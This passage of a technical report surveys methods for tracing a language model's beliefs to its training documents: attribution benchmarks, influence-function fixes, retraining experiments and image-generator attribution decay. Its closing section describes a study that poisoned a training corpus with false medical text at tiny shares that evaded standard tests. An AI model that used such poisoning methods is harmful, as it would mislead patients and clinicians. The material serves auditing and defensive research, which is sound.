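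Two benchmarks from 2026 use longer and more varied documents. FakeWiki, from Microsoft, tests whether a method can find the article behind an answer when the wording of the question changes. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark, from Northeastern University and MIT, changes one feature of the training data at a time to find out why gradient methods fail.

### What invention settles

An easier design takes real facts and changes the answers. *DATE-LM* picked 20 entities that were answers to real questions and replaced each with a different entity in half of its training examples. After training, Pythia-1b gave the substituted answer only 9 per cent of the time and the true answer 29 per cent of the time. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 14 and 57 per cent. This left few false beliefs to trace, because the models probably already knew many of the true answers and half of the training examples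 still supported them.

Invented facts have no such competition, but a model can still guess them. A made-up Norwegian composer, for example, probably speaks Norwegian. To limit such guessing, *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of 1,500 documents about 100 invented stories, tells the language model that writes its questions to avoid answers that follow from real-world knowledge. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) used real Wikipedia passages as templates and had a language model replace the names. This guards less well against guessing because a rewritten passage may keep the original's general pattern.

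Inventing a fact also identifies only the group of documents that could have taught it. If ten documents state the fact, the model learned it from some or all of them, and only retraining without a given document can show whether that document was necessary.

### FakeWiki

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, May 2026) introduced FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 fabricated encyclopaedia articles of up to 500 words, written by three language models. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and asked a language model whether each title named something real. This filter checked only the titles, so an article about an imaginary thing could still contain some true facts.

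Each article has up to three kinds of variant:

- A paraphrase keeps the facts and changes the wording.
- A "retro-generated" document hides the facts in an article on an unrelated subject, for example in a footnote or caption.
- An anti-document keeps the subject and most of the wording, but deletes or changes the facts needed to answer the questions.

An anti-document resembles the right article closely without supporting the answer, so it should catch methods that match only topics.

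Li and colleagues trained nine existing chat models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, for three passes over this text. They then asked the models five short questions about each article, using questions that were not in the training data. Each question came in five wordings: a plain version, one with many words replaced by unrelated ones, one set in a role-play, one with irrelevant sentences added, and one rewritten as an indirect prompt such as a riddle.

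Each method searched all the articles and their variants for the source of each response. The table shows recall@10 in per cent, averaged over the nine models. A trace counts as a success if the top ten results contain at least one valid version of the article.

| Wording | Best search method | Internal activations plus search | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
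| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The first column shows the best result from eleven search methods, chosen separately for each model and wording, which makes it a demanding baseline. An abstract on Microsoft's website gives a lower average of 35.0, because Li and colleagues compared only seven search methods there. Neither version includes BM25. The nearest equivalent was MinHash, which measures how much two texts overlap in short sequences of words. A five-word answer can hardly overlap with a 500-word article, and MinHash found almost nothing. FakeWiki therefore doesn't show that its new methods are better than good keyword search. It also didn't test gradient methods.

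### What the activations and the ranker add

SteerFuse is the method in the second column. The last layer of a language model has a list of numbers for every token, and the model gives higher probability to tokens whose lists better match its current internal state. SteerFuse adds up the lists for the tokens in the answer and compares the total with the model's average internal state as the model reads a candidate document. A close match suggests that reading the document makes the model more likely to produce the answer's words.

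SteerFuse then combines this score with an embedding search. The combination scored only 2.0 points higher on average than the better of its two parts, and Li and colleagues credit the search with about 96 per cent of the gain from combining the two. Activations helped most, by about 7.5 points, when the question's words had been replaced.

The ranker, called ScoringModel, is a small neural network that learns from examples. It converts a response and a document into two lists of numbers and measures the cosine similarity $c$ between them. During training, each response comes with a valid document and several wrong ones, including anti-documents and near matches from a search. Training lowers

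$$-\log\frac{e^{c_{+}/0.05}}{e^{c_{+}/0.05}+\sum_{j}e^{c_{j}/0.05}},$$

where $c_{+}$ is the similarity to the valid document and the $c_j$ are the similarities to the wrong ones. Suppose that the valid article has a similarity of 0.8 and its anti-document, the only wrong candidate, has 0.7. Dividing by 0.05 turns this gap of 0.1 into a gap of 2, so the valid article gets 88 per cent of the total weight. The loss is then 0.13, and further training would widen the gap.

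To learn this, the ranker needs answers whose sources are known. Li and colleagues trained it on 80 per cent of the articles (about 2,800, with five questions each) and tested it on the rest. An auditor investigating an ordinary chatbot has no answers with known sources, since the origin of the chatbot's beliefs is what the auditor wants to find out. The auditor could create some by planting invented articles, but only with permission to train the model. Even then, a ranker trained on short encyclopaedia articles might do badly on forum posts or news reports. FakeWiki does not test this, because its held-out articles come from the same three generators as its training articles.

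### How to read the FakeWiki scores

The ranker may depend more on the question than on what the model learned. On plain questions, its recall was between 76.5 and 78.2 per cent for all nine models. Its input can include the text of the question, which was its most useful input for plain wordings. A question that names an invented subject may identify the article whatever the model answers. A good control would be to run the ranker on answers from a model that had never trained on the articles. If it did equally well, its score would show only that it can match questions to articles.

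Li and colleagues found the largest improvements over search on the larger models, and suggest that larger models' internal states contain more information about where an answer came from. The individual results support this only weakly, because the ranker's advantage grew mostly through a decline in search performance. Averaged over the four altered wordings, the ranker's recall rose only from 49.2 per cent on Llama-3.2-1B to 51.1 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, while the best search method's recall fell from 44.4 to 24.2 per cent.

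The measure also makes the task easier than the design suggests. A method needs to find only one valid version, so it can score 100 per cent without ever finding the disguised documents. It can also rank the anti-document first and still succeed if the real article appears in the next nine places. Requiring a valid version in first place lowers the ranker's score on plain questions from 78 to 60 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

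Other features could make the scores too low. The scores cover all the models' responses, correct or not, so part of the failure on indirect questions may come from models that did not understand the riddle. The training text also apparently included the anti-documents. If a model repeated an altered fact from one of them, the benchmark would count the true source as a wrong answer.

The most serious gap for an auditor is that nothing in a list of ten documents shows whether it contains the source. With an average recall of 52.2 per cent, nearly half of the lists don't. Li and colleagues call for future methods to report calibrated confidence, so that traces given 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. They also warn against treating a high rank as proof that a document caused an answer.

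### Changing one feature at a time

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which covers the gradient methods that FakeWiki leaves out. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of invented fact.

In the first task, each fact is a made-up function that returns the same made-up value for every number. The names of the function and the value are new tokens that the researchers added to the model's vocabulary, so the model can't have learned anything about them in pretraining. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 described each function in documents of 109 to 170 words, in styles ranging from a tutorial to a cheat sheet. The questions use a phrase that the documents never contain, such as "The output of f7(67) is".

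In the second task, each fact is a sorting rule. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue, and one without a red strap goes to the Cedar queue. The documents give the rule and eight worked cases, while the questions describe new cases with different nouns, such as "valise" instead of "suitcase".

Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents that state each fact, $N$, from 1 to 50. For each question, they measured the share of the $N$ correct documents that ranked in the top $N$. They also made a version of the function task with distractors, one for each fact document. A distractor copies the format of the question and ends with the correct value, but is about a different function. The table shows results for 50 facts, and a random ranking would score 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them.

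| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRAK, with distractors | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC, with distractors | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| BM25, with distractors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

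A version of TrackStar without some of its corrections never scored above 0.22 on the function task. EK-FAC scored at most 0.32 on sorting rules, and TRAK scored at most 0.03.

BM25 did well because each function has a unique name, which appears in both the question and the right documents. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence of how well methods trace claims that sources express in different words, and Yu and colleagues call for future datasets that remove this shortcut. BM25 also ranked the documents in seconds, whereas the job that produced the EK-FAC scores for 5,000 documents and 200 questions took 39 hours on one GPU.

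Part of TRAK's decline comes from compressing the gradients. The version in the table reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers per gradient, recall fell less, from 0.97 to 0.51.

The number of times each document was repeated also changed with the number of documents. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so a fact's document appeared 200 times if it was the only one, and each appeared four times if there were 50. The model therefore saw each fact about equally often, regardless of the number of documents. On the web, a claim found on more pages would usually also appear more often in training.

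The number of different facts had less effect on most methods, but at ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 with 50 facts to 0.22 with 100. This is a bad sign for the ordinary form of EK-FAC, because a real training corpus contains far more facts.

### Why confident predictions disappear from the score

The explanation that Yu and colleagues propose starts with the loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token in a training document. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$. The alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Both depend on the parameters only through $p$, so the chain rule gives

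$$\nabla(-\log p)=-\frac{1}{p}\nabla p,\qquad \nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\nabla p.$$

Dividing one by the other shows that

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy multiplies the length by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's predicted probability. A token predicted at 0.99 therefore gets a weight of 0.01, and a token predicted at 0.20 gets a weight of 0.80.

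After training, the model predicts the answer token almost perfectly wherever it appears in a fact's documents. Incidental words, such as the numbers in a worked example, remain harder to predict. For example, if the answer token's log-odds gradient has a product of 10 with the query's gradient and an incidental word's has a product of 0.5, using the cross-entropy gradient instead reduces these products to 0.1 and 0.4. The incidental word then contributes four times as much to the document's score.

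Summing or averaging the scores of all the tokens makes this worse, since the answer is only a few tokens in a document of about 240. Yu and colleagues call this effect dilution. In one document about a sorting rule, the names of items had the highest cross-entropy scores, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the names of the queues scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

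The factor $1-p$ belongs in the influence function because another training step on a token that the model already predicts at 0.99 would change the parameters very little. But an auditor wants to know which documents taught the model the fact, and most of that learning happened before $p$ reached 0.99. Log-odds scores recover evidence of the earlier learning, but they no longer estimate the effect of one more training step.

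Redundancy can also lower a document's influence because the influence function divides by curvature, which is greater in directions that many documents share. As more documents state a fact, this division shrinks the part of each gradient that carries the fact more than the part that carries details specific to that document. A belief with 50 sources may also persist when any one of them is removed, so a perfect measure of leave-one-out effects could score badly on this benchmark. However, EK-FAC recovered all the right documents in the function task when the loss was changed but its curvature estimate was not, so the factor $1-p$ probably explains most of its decline there.

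### Two repairs

The first repair is to compute gradients with the negative log-odds. The second is to score a document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens, which leaves out most of the incidental text. The table shows the effect of each repair on EK-FAC and on a plain dot product of gradients, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact.

| Task and method | No repair | Top ten tokens only | Log-odds only | Both |
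|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions: dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions: EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors: dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors: EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules: dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules: EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Across six gradient methods and all the tasks, the two repairs together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. TrackStar gained the least and the plain dot product the most.

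Document length accounts for much of the damage from distractors. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a fact document about 240, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the fact document's evidence about 20 times as much. With log-odds gradients, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised the dot product's recall from 0.05 to 0.85, without selecting tokens. On web text, a short page with the right phrasing could similarly outrank a long article that contains the evidence.

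Even with both repairs, TrackStar averaged only 0.13 when there were distractors. On sorting rules, no gradient method came near BM25's perfect score. Some of these low scores may reflect weak learning more than poor tracing. With three documents per rule, the model chose the right queue 69 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. But with 50 documents it was right 96 per cent of the time, and EK-FAC with both repairs still found only 41 per cent of the right documents.

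The log-odds repair also conflicts with earlier advice. Chang and colleagues improved TRAK by applying the factor $1-p$ to each token separately, whereas Yu and colleagues improve it by removing the factor. The data may explain the difference. In a large collection of ordinary sentences, most tokens that a model predicts confidently are uninformative, such as the second half of a common phrase, so the factor helps by suppressing them. In the invented documents, the confidently predicted tokens include the answer. An auditor has no labelled sources to show which situation applies or how many top tokens to keep.

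The best evidence that the log-odds repair also works on real facts comes from the removal test on FTRACE-TREX, in which Yu and colleagues deleted each method's highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. Besides its effect on TRAK, the repair made accuracy fall by 44 percentage points instead of 30 for EK-FAC, and by 22 instead of 7 for the dot product. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference.

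This test measures influence directly, so its result is more useful to an auditor than high recall on invented functions. But as with the repaired TRAK, deleting the examples that the repaired EK-FAC selected also lowered accuracy on other facts involving the same relations, here by about 15 points. If an example taught the model only a general pattern of answering, its publisher's reliability has little bearing on any one fact.

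### Fine-tuning and pretraining

Both benchmarks add invented facts to a finished model, whereas an auditor usually wants to trace facts that the model learned in pretraining. FakeWiki imitates pretraining more closely, because its models were trained on whole articles, three times each, to predict every next token. But the articles came after all the models' other training, in one block and in one style. In pretraining, a page appears among billions of unrelated pages, and later training may partly overwrite what the model learned from it.

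The Controlled Attribution Benchmark is further from pretraining. Yu and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains small matrices added to it. The gradient methods used only the 130 million parameters in these matrices. This limits the search to the part of the model that learned the new material, which an auditor of a pretrained model can't do.

The repetition is also unusual, since developers rarely show a model the same web page 200 times. Fine-tuning damaged the model's other knowledge so much that a developer would not release it. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 49.5 per cent to between 19.7 and 33.9 per cent, depending on the task.

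Some evidence suggests that models store fine-tuned material differently from what they learn in pretraining. *TuCo* (2025) describes a study by Jain and colleagues, who found in synthetic tasks that fine-tuning tends to form "wrappers" around existing abilities. These wrappers usually occupied a small part of the network, and further fine-tuning easily removed them. If invented facts also end up in a small, separate part of a model, they may be easier to trace than facts from pretraining.

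Models may also recognise invented documents as artificial. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original model to rate how synthetic their planted documents seemed, it gave high ratings on most topics, often nearly as high as for documents that carried an explicit warning. This is another way planted text may differ from an ordinary web page, though it doesn't show that the model stores the contents differently.

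These differences suggest that the repaired methods would do worse in real audits than their near-perfect scores on invented functions imply. The problem with confident predictions probably carries over, because a pretrained model also predicts well-known facts with high probability. A benchmark could test both points by scattering invented passages through a pretraining corpus, training a model on it, and then trying to trace the invented facts back to those passages.

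## Removing a fact's evidence and retraining the model

Experimenters can also remove real facts from the training text and train a new model without them. This method, called counterfactual retraining, is the most direct way to find out whether a belief depends on particular documents. In Park and colleagues' removal test, the model may have already learned the deleted facts in pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by training every model from scratch, which let them control all of the models' training text.

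### Taking the sentences out

The researchers first split the training text into sentences that carry a certain property and everything else. They then train one model on all the text and another on only the text without those sentences, to confirm that the property came from them. Finally, they check whether influence functions, applied to the first model, rank those sentences highly.

The models use the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The facts come from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. BEAR tests each fact by having the model rank between 5 and 60 possible answers. One model was trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The two entities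 appear together at least ten times for only 601 of the facts in Common Corpus, compared with 3,221 in Wikipedia.

For each of these supported facts that a model had learned, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities, including by other names or through related words such as "Polish". They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of the entities if it had fewer than 30,000 mentions in the corpus. They kept other mentions of very common entities, such as France, because removing them all would have changed the corpus too much.

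### How many facts survived

Removing the evidence had surprisingly little effect. Accuracy on supported facts fell from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent for Common Corpus and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent for Wikipedia.

The losses and the gains were each larger than these net changes. The full Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts. The filtered model lost 261 of them and kept about 400, but it also correctly answered about 160 that the full model had got wrong. With Common Corpus, the full model knew about 113 facts, and the filtered model lost 52, kept about 61 and gained about 30. In both cases, the filtered model still knew more than half of the facts the full model knew, even without the sentences that supposedly taught them.

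Incomplete filtering is one possible reason. A sentence may refer to a person or place in a way that a list of aliases doesn't cover, and Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their matching may have missed some such sentences. The models may also have reached some answers without seeing any sentence that states them. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Christoph and colleagues, in which models recalled facts whose entities never appeared together in the matched text. Christoph and colleagues attribute this to transfer from related facts and to a general tendency to favour certain answers.

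If the filter missed some sentences, the belief still rests on published text, which an auditor could find with a better search. If the model guessed, even a perfect filter for that fact would not remove the belief.

Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between facts. For example, removing Warsaw from the training text makes the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic, so it can answer "Prague" instead.

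Some of the 261 facts may have been lost by chance rather than because of the deletions. The two models started from the same random parameters but were trained on their data in different orders, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. If a different order can turn wrong answers into right ones, it can also do the reverse. A second model trained on the full text in another order would have shown how many answers change by chance. When Yu and colleagues trained such controls for the FTRACE removal test, the controls failed on 14 per cent of the facts that the original model got right.

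The result also depends on the scoring method. Sindlinger and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens, which favours short answers. When they divided by length instead, the Wikipedia models' accuracy fell only from 7.9 to 7.1 per cent after filtering, and the Common Corpus models' accuracy rose from 7.4 to 8.9 per cent. The small drop in overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how much the models relied on the deleted sentences. Which facts each model lost is more informative, although chance affects that too.

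### What the influence functions recovered

The third step uses only questions that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model did not. To isolate the property, Sindlinger and colleagues compare a sentence's influence on a right answer, $s^{+}$, with its influence on a wrong one, $s^{-}$:

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^{+})-I(z,s^{-}).$$

If $s^{+}$ gives Warsaw as the capital of Poland and $s^{-}$ gives Prague, a training sentence that only makes the model better at talking about capitals should help both about equally. Its score, the influence on $s^{+}$ minus the influence on $s^{-}$, should then be close to zero. An auditor who doesn't know the right answer can't do this subtraction. For facts, however, ranking sentences by their influence on the correct answer alone gave similar results.

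The table compares facts with four English grammar rules, using the models trained on the most text. It gives precision@10 for the best of three influence methods. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the grammar questions and close to zero on the facts.

| What the experimenters removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Questions tested in step three | Precision@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 86% |
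| "I'm not playing anymore" (not without "not") | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" (not "Which ran girls?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 30% |
| Facts in Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 35% |
| Facts in Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 26% |

For facts, at least 65 per cent of the top-ranked sentences did not name both entities. K-FAC is a simpler relative of the EK-FAC method used at Anthropic. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19 per cent of the top ten sentences named both entities and 66 per cent named only one. Some of the rest named neither and shared only the wording of the relation, such as "capital of". Between 4 and 9 per cent of the sentences stated the same relation with a different answer.

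The scoring rule makes these results look worse than they are. The filter deleted many sentences that name only the rarer entity, but a deleted sentence counts as correct in the precision figures only if it names both entities. A sentence about a little-known politician's career could have helped the model learn where she was born and still count as an error.

The choice of candidates, by contrast, probably makes the measured precision too high. To save computation, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked only a fixed sample of 5 million sentences plus the deleted sentences for each fact, whereas the Wikipedia corpus has 195.6 million. Adding the rest could only push the right sentences further down the ranking.

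Grammar gave better results, but the 86 per cent for "there are few cars" is based on 69 questions, and removing the relevant sentences barely affected the model's overall accuracy on that rule. The construction is also common in English, so a method has many right sentences to choose from, while a fact may have only a few dozen. On the rule about "himself" and "herself", where retraining had a much larger effect, the best influence method reached only 30 per cent. BM25 scored 100 per cent on that rule because the reflexive pronouns themselves identify the right sentences.

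The sentences that lacked the target property were often still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself", because both require the model to match a pronoun to "the boy". Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influence functions find relevant text on average, though not always text with the property the researchers were tracing.

These experiments used small models. The largest uses the GPT-2 medium design, with about 355 million parameters, and the Wikipedia model got only 13.4 per cent of the facts in BEAR right. The study also used a single random seed for each amount of text. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating everything they report would take about 730 hours on one GPU, so other researchers could feasibly repeat it with more seeds. Doing the same for a commercial model would take far more computing.

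### Switching off sources in an image generator

Retraining once per source quickly becomes impractical as a collection grows. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT avoided repeated retraining by building an image generator with parts they could switch off, described in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026).

A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture step by step. According to WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, Dai and Gifford trained many small diffusion models, each on a different slice of the images, and combined them into an ensemble. To see what the ensemble would have produced without a particular image, they switched off every model that had trained on it. The slices partly overlap, Diario TI reports, and the prompt and starting noise stay the same, so different noise can't explain any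 change in the picture.

Dai and Gifford generate an alternate version of the picture for each source they remove. They define the counterfactual radius as the distance between the original and the alternate that differs most from it. If the radius is small, no single source had much effect on the picture.

Researchers trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. Depending on the collection, they removed one image, every photograph of one person or every work by one artist. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows an example from a model trained on the work of 744 artists, along with the versions it would have produced without each artist in turn.

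The radius shrinks as the training set grows. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay and report that it follows an inverse power law, with the radius proportional to a negative power of the number of images. Clubic's *Pourquoi il devient presque impossible de retrouver l'origine d'une image générée* gives an $R^2$ of 0.85 for distances measured in pixels, so the law fits well but not perfectly. Clubic also claims that doubling the number of photographs cuts the effect of each by much more than half. That doesn't follow from the $R^2$, which measures how well the curve fits, not its steepness.

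Attribution rarely vanished, even where it had decayed a lot. Clubic reports that in a test with handwritten digits, the radius was exactly zero for 14 of 3,731 images. For each of the others, removing at least one source had some effect, however slight.

An ensemble might dilute its sources by design, since each component contributes only part of the result. Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale and found the same decline. They also checked whether the decline arose only because one image is a smaller share of a larger collection. WebWire reports that the decline persisted when they kept the removed share constant.

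Some methods attribute a generated image to the training image that looks most like it. Diario TI reports that the estimated share of false attributions made this way rose with the size of the training collection. A larger collection is more likely to contain a lookalike for any generated image, and the generated image depends less on any one training image, so a close match is weaker evidence of a cause. The same reasoning applies directly to searching training text for close matches.

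The same reasoning suggests caution about keyword matches in a corpus of trillions of tokens, but nobody has shown that attribution decay happens in language models. Diario TI says the findings can't automatically be extended to language models, or to commercial image generators, which Dai and Gifford did not test. The findings also don't rule out memorisation, where a model reproduces a particular training image.

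Facts may follow a different pattern. A new photograph of a face shares a lot with every other photograph of a face, so each addition makes the others less necessary. But adding a billion web pages to a corpus doesn't replace the only page that gives an obscure politician's birthplace. The number of pages that support a claim probably matters more than the size of the corpus. A model might depend on a single page for a rare fact, however much text it was trained on, while no one page would be necessary for a common fact.

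### When every source is dispensable

According to WebWire, Dai argues that if removing any single piece of training data leaves the output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one piece. This is reasonable for single pieces, but the press release goes further and says that the connection between training data and output "has disappeared". Without any training data, the generator would produce only noise, so the output must depend on the data somehow.

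What has happened is overdetermination. Suppose that $k$ pages state a fact and that each one, read alone, would have a probability $r$ of teaching it to the model. If the pages work independently, the probability that the model learns the fact is

$$1-(1-r)^k.$$

With five pages and $r=0.5$, this is 0.969. Removing one page lowers it to 0.938, a drop of 0.031, which an auditor would probably dismiss. Removing all five lowers it to zero. The drops from removing each page on its own add up to 0.156, so testing the pages one at a time accounts for only 16 per cent of their combined effect. With 20 pages, removing any one would lower it by about one in a million.

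Ordinary influence functions have the same problem. They are linear, so they estimate the effect of removing several documents as the sum of the effects of removing each one. Even if every individual estimate were perfect, the estimate for all five pages would be 0.156 instead of 0.969. The scores of redundant documents can also fall as their number grows, as happened with the invented facts.

Adding up the effects of removing pages separately can also overstate their combined effect. A model may need one page for a politician's year of birth and another for the date of an election to work out her age when she won. Removing either page or both would eliminate that belief. If losing the belief counts as an effect of 1, the separate effects add up to 2, but removing both pages has an effect of 1.

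### Removing sources in groups

Testing a whole group at once avoids these sums, but the group has to be a meaningful one. To extend the earlier example with the number 11, suppose that a million training values have a mean of 5 and a fifth of them are 11s. Deleting all the 11s would lower the mean to 3.5, whereas deleting a random fifth of the values would barely change it, because the remaining values would look much like the full set.

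Attribution decay may have persisted when Dai and Gifford removed a constant share of the data partly because the remaining data resembled what they removed, so the model lost little. Decay is therefore weak evidence about groups that share some distinctive content, which the remaining data may lack. Diario TI notes that the paper distinguishes attribution to an individual unit from analysis of groups of data or the whole collection.

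Sindlinger and colleagues grouped sentences by the fact they support, and Dai and Gifford grouped images by person or artist. An auditor who doubts a publisher would need to group documents by source and include copies on other sites. Deleting one site's version of a sentence while its duplicates remain would be a poor test of whether the model depends on the original source. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed repeated sentences from their sample of Common Corpus, 52 per cent of the 341 million sentences disappeared, many of them boilerplate from patents and government filings.

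If a belief disappears when the model is retrained without a publisher's pages, then something in those pages was necessary for it, although the result doesn't show which page. If the belief survives, the auditor can't yet rule out the publisher as a source, because its pages might be enough to create the belief by themselves even if another source also does so when they are removed.

A further experiment can distinguish these cases. The auditor first removes everything that supports the claim and confirms that the belief disappears. The auditor then puts back only the suspect publisher's pages and trains another model to see whether they are enough to produce the belief. With five pages like those in the example, no page is necessary, but each would be enough on its own half the time. The test requires an extra training run for each publisher, and it can't be used if the belief survives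 the first deletion, as most of the facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment did.

### Noise between training runs

Earlier researchers had reported that influence functions fail to predict the effect of removing one training example and retraining the model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that this leave-one-out test is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset only slightly changes which models training is likely to produce, while two runs on identical data can differ a great deal by chance. Even a perfect estimate of the effect would therefore correlate poorly with the change measured in a single retrained model.

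A rough calculation shows how much retraining this could require. Suppose that the probability a model gives to some answer varies between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and that removing a document changes the average by $\delta$. With $n$ runs on each version of the data, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Making the difference twice as large as its standard error requires

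$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 10 percentage points and one page changes the average by 1 point, an auditor needs 800 runs with the page and 800 without it. If a group of pages changes the average by 20 points, two runs with the group and two without it are enough. Removing pages in groups therefore helps with noise as well as with redundancy.

Their distributional definition of influence takes this noise into account. If $\mu$ is the distribution of some measured output over many training runs, the distributional influence of an example $z$ is

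$$\Delta\left(\mu_{\text{with }z},\ \mu_{\text{without }z}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. It could be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The choice of measure can change how much influence a page appears to have. Suppose every model trained with a certain page assigns a claim a probability of 0.5, while half the models trained without it assign 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so the page has no influence as measured by the mean. But removing the page raises the variance from 0 to 0.16, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.4. A model trained without the page would probably either hold the belief firmly or reject it, depending on chance.

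Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate such changes without retraining. They train several models, calculate how each model's parameters would have changed if the example had been given less weight in training, and shift the parameters accordingly. They then estimate the distributional influence by comparing the outputs before and after the shift. In a test on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, they removed a set of examples and found that the predicted distribution was closer than the original to the distribution from models that were actually retrained. In another test, they picked out handwritten digits whose removal should make the outputs less variable, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

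Both networks were far smaller than a language model, and neither test involved factual claims. Training several copies of a large model would also be expensive, even without retraining them for each document removed.

An auditor usually has a single finished model and may want to explain its beliefs, but the new definition describes how a document changes the range of models that a training procedure could produce. A page could raise the chance of a false belief from 40 to 60 per cent, and a model that holds the belief might still have acquired it without the page. Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. It used one training run on each version of the text, so its totals over hundreds of facts are more reliable than the result for any one of the 261.

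## Medical falsehoods planted in a training corpus

Adding text to a corpus shows what is enough to change a model, whereas deleting text shows what the model needed to hold a belief. Experimenters who add falsehoods also know exactly where those falsehoods are. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University planted false medical text in copies of a training corpus and trained models on them. A very small share of false text made harmful answers more common, and standard medical tests did not reveal the damage.

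An auditor works in reverse, starting from a false output and looking for planted text. CodeTracer, a tool published in July 2026, does this for computer code.

### The New York University experiment

The corpus was the Pile, a public collection that many developers have used for training. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5 per cent of the Pile's documents refer to these topics. In some copies of the Pile, false text replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the material on one of the three fields.

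Models trained on these copies gave more harmful answers about the targeted topics and about medical subjects that the planted text did not cover. The second effect makes tracing harder, because the planted text can make a false claim more likely even if no planted document states it. A search for the claim then can't lead to the planted text.

The researchers altered copies of a dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial chatbot. However, NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, describes the work as injecting misinformation into models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

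The researchers then reduced the share of false text. In the smallest test, false text about vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the paper as reporting "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". TechSpot reports that over 7 per cent of the answers in this test contained incorrect information.

These figures can be read in two ways. Suppose they describe the same answers and the rate was exactly 7 per cent. If the increase was 4.8 percentage points, the rate without the planted text would have been 2.2 per cent, and the planted text would account for about two-thirds of the false answers. If the increase was 4.8 per cent of the original rate, that rate would have been about 6.7 per cent, and the planted text would account for only about one false answer in 20. In either case, an auditor who knew the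 corpus was poisoned could still be wrong to blame the planted text for a particular false answer.

The evidence at this level is also fairly weak. The physician Babatunde Carew gives a p-value of 0.038, meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the planted text had no effect. He also criticises the study for using only one training dataset.

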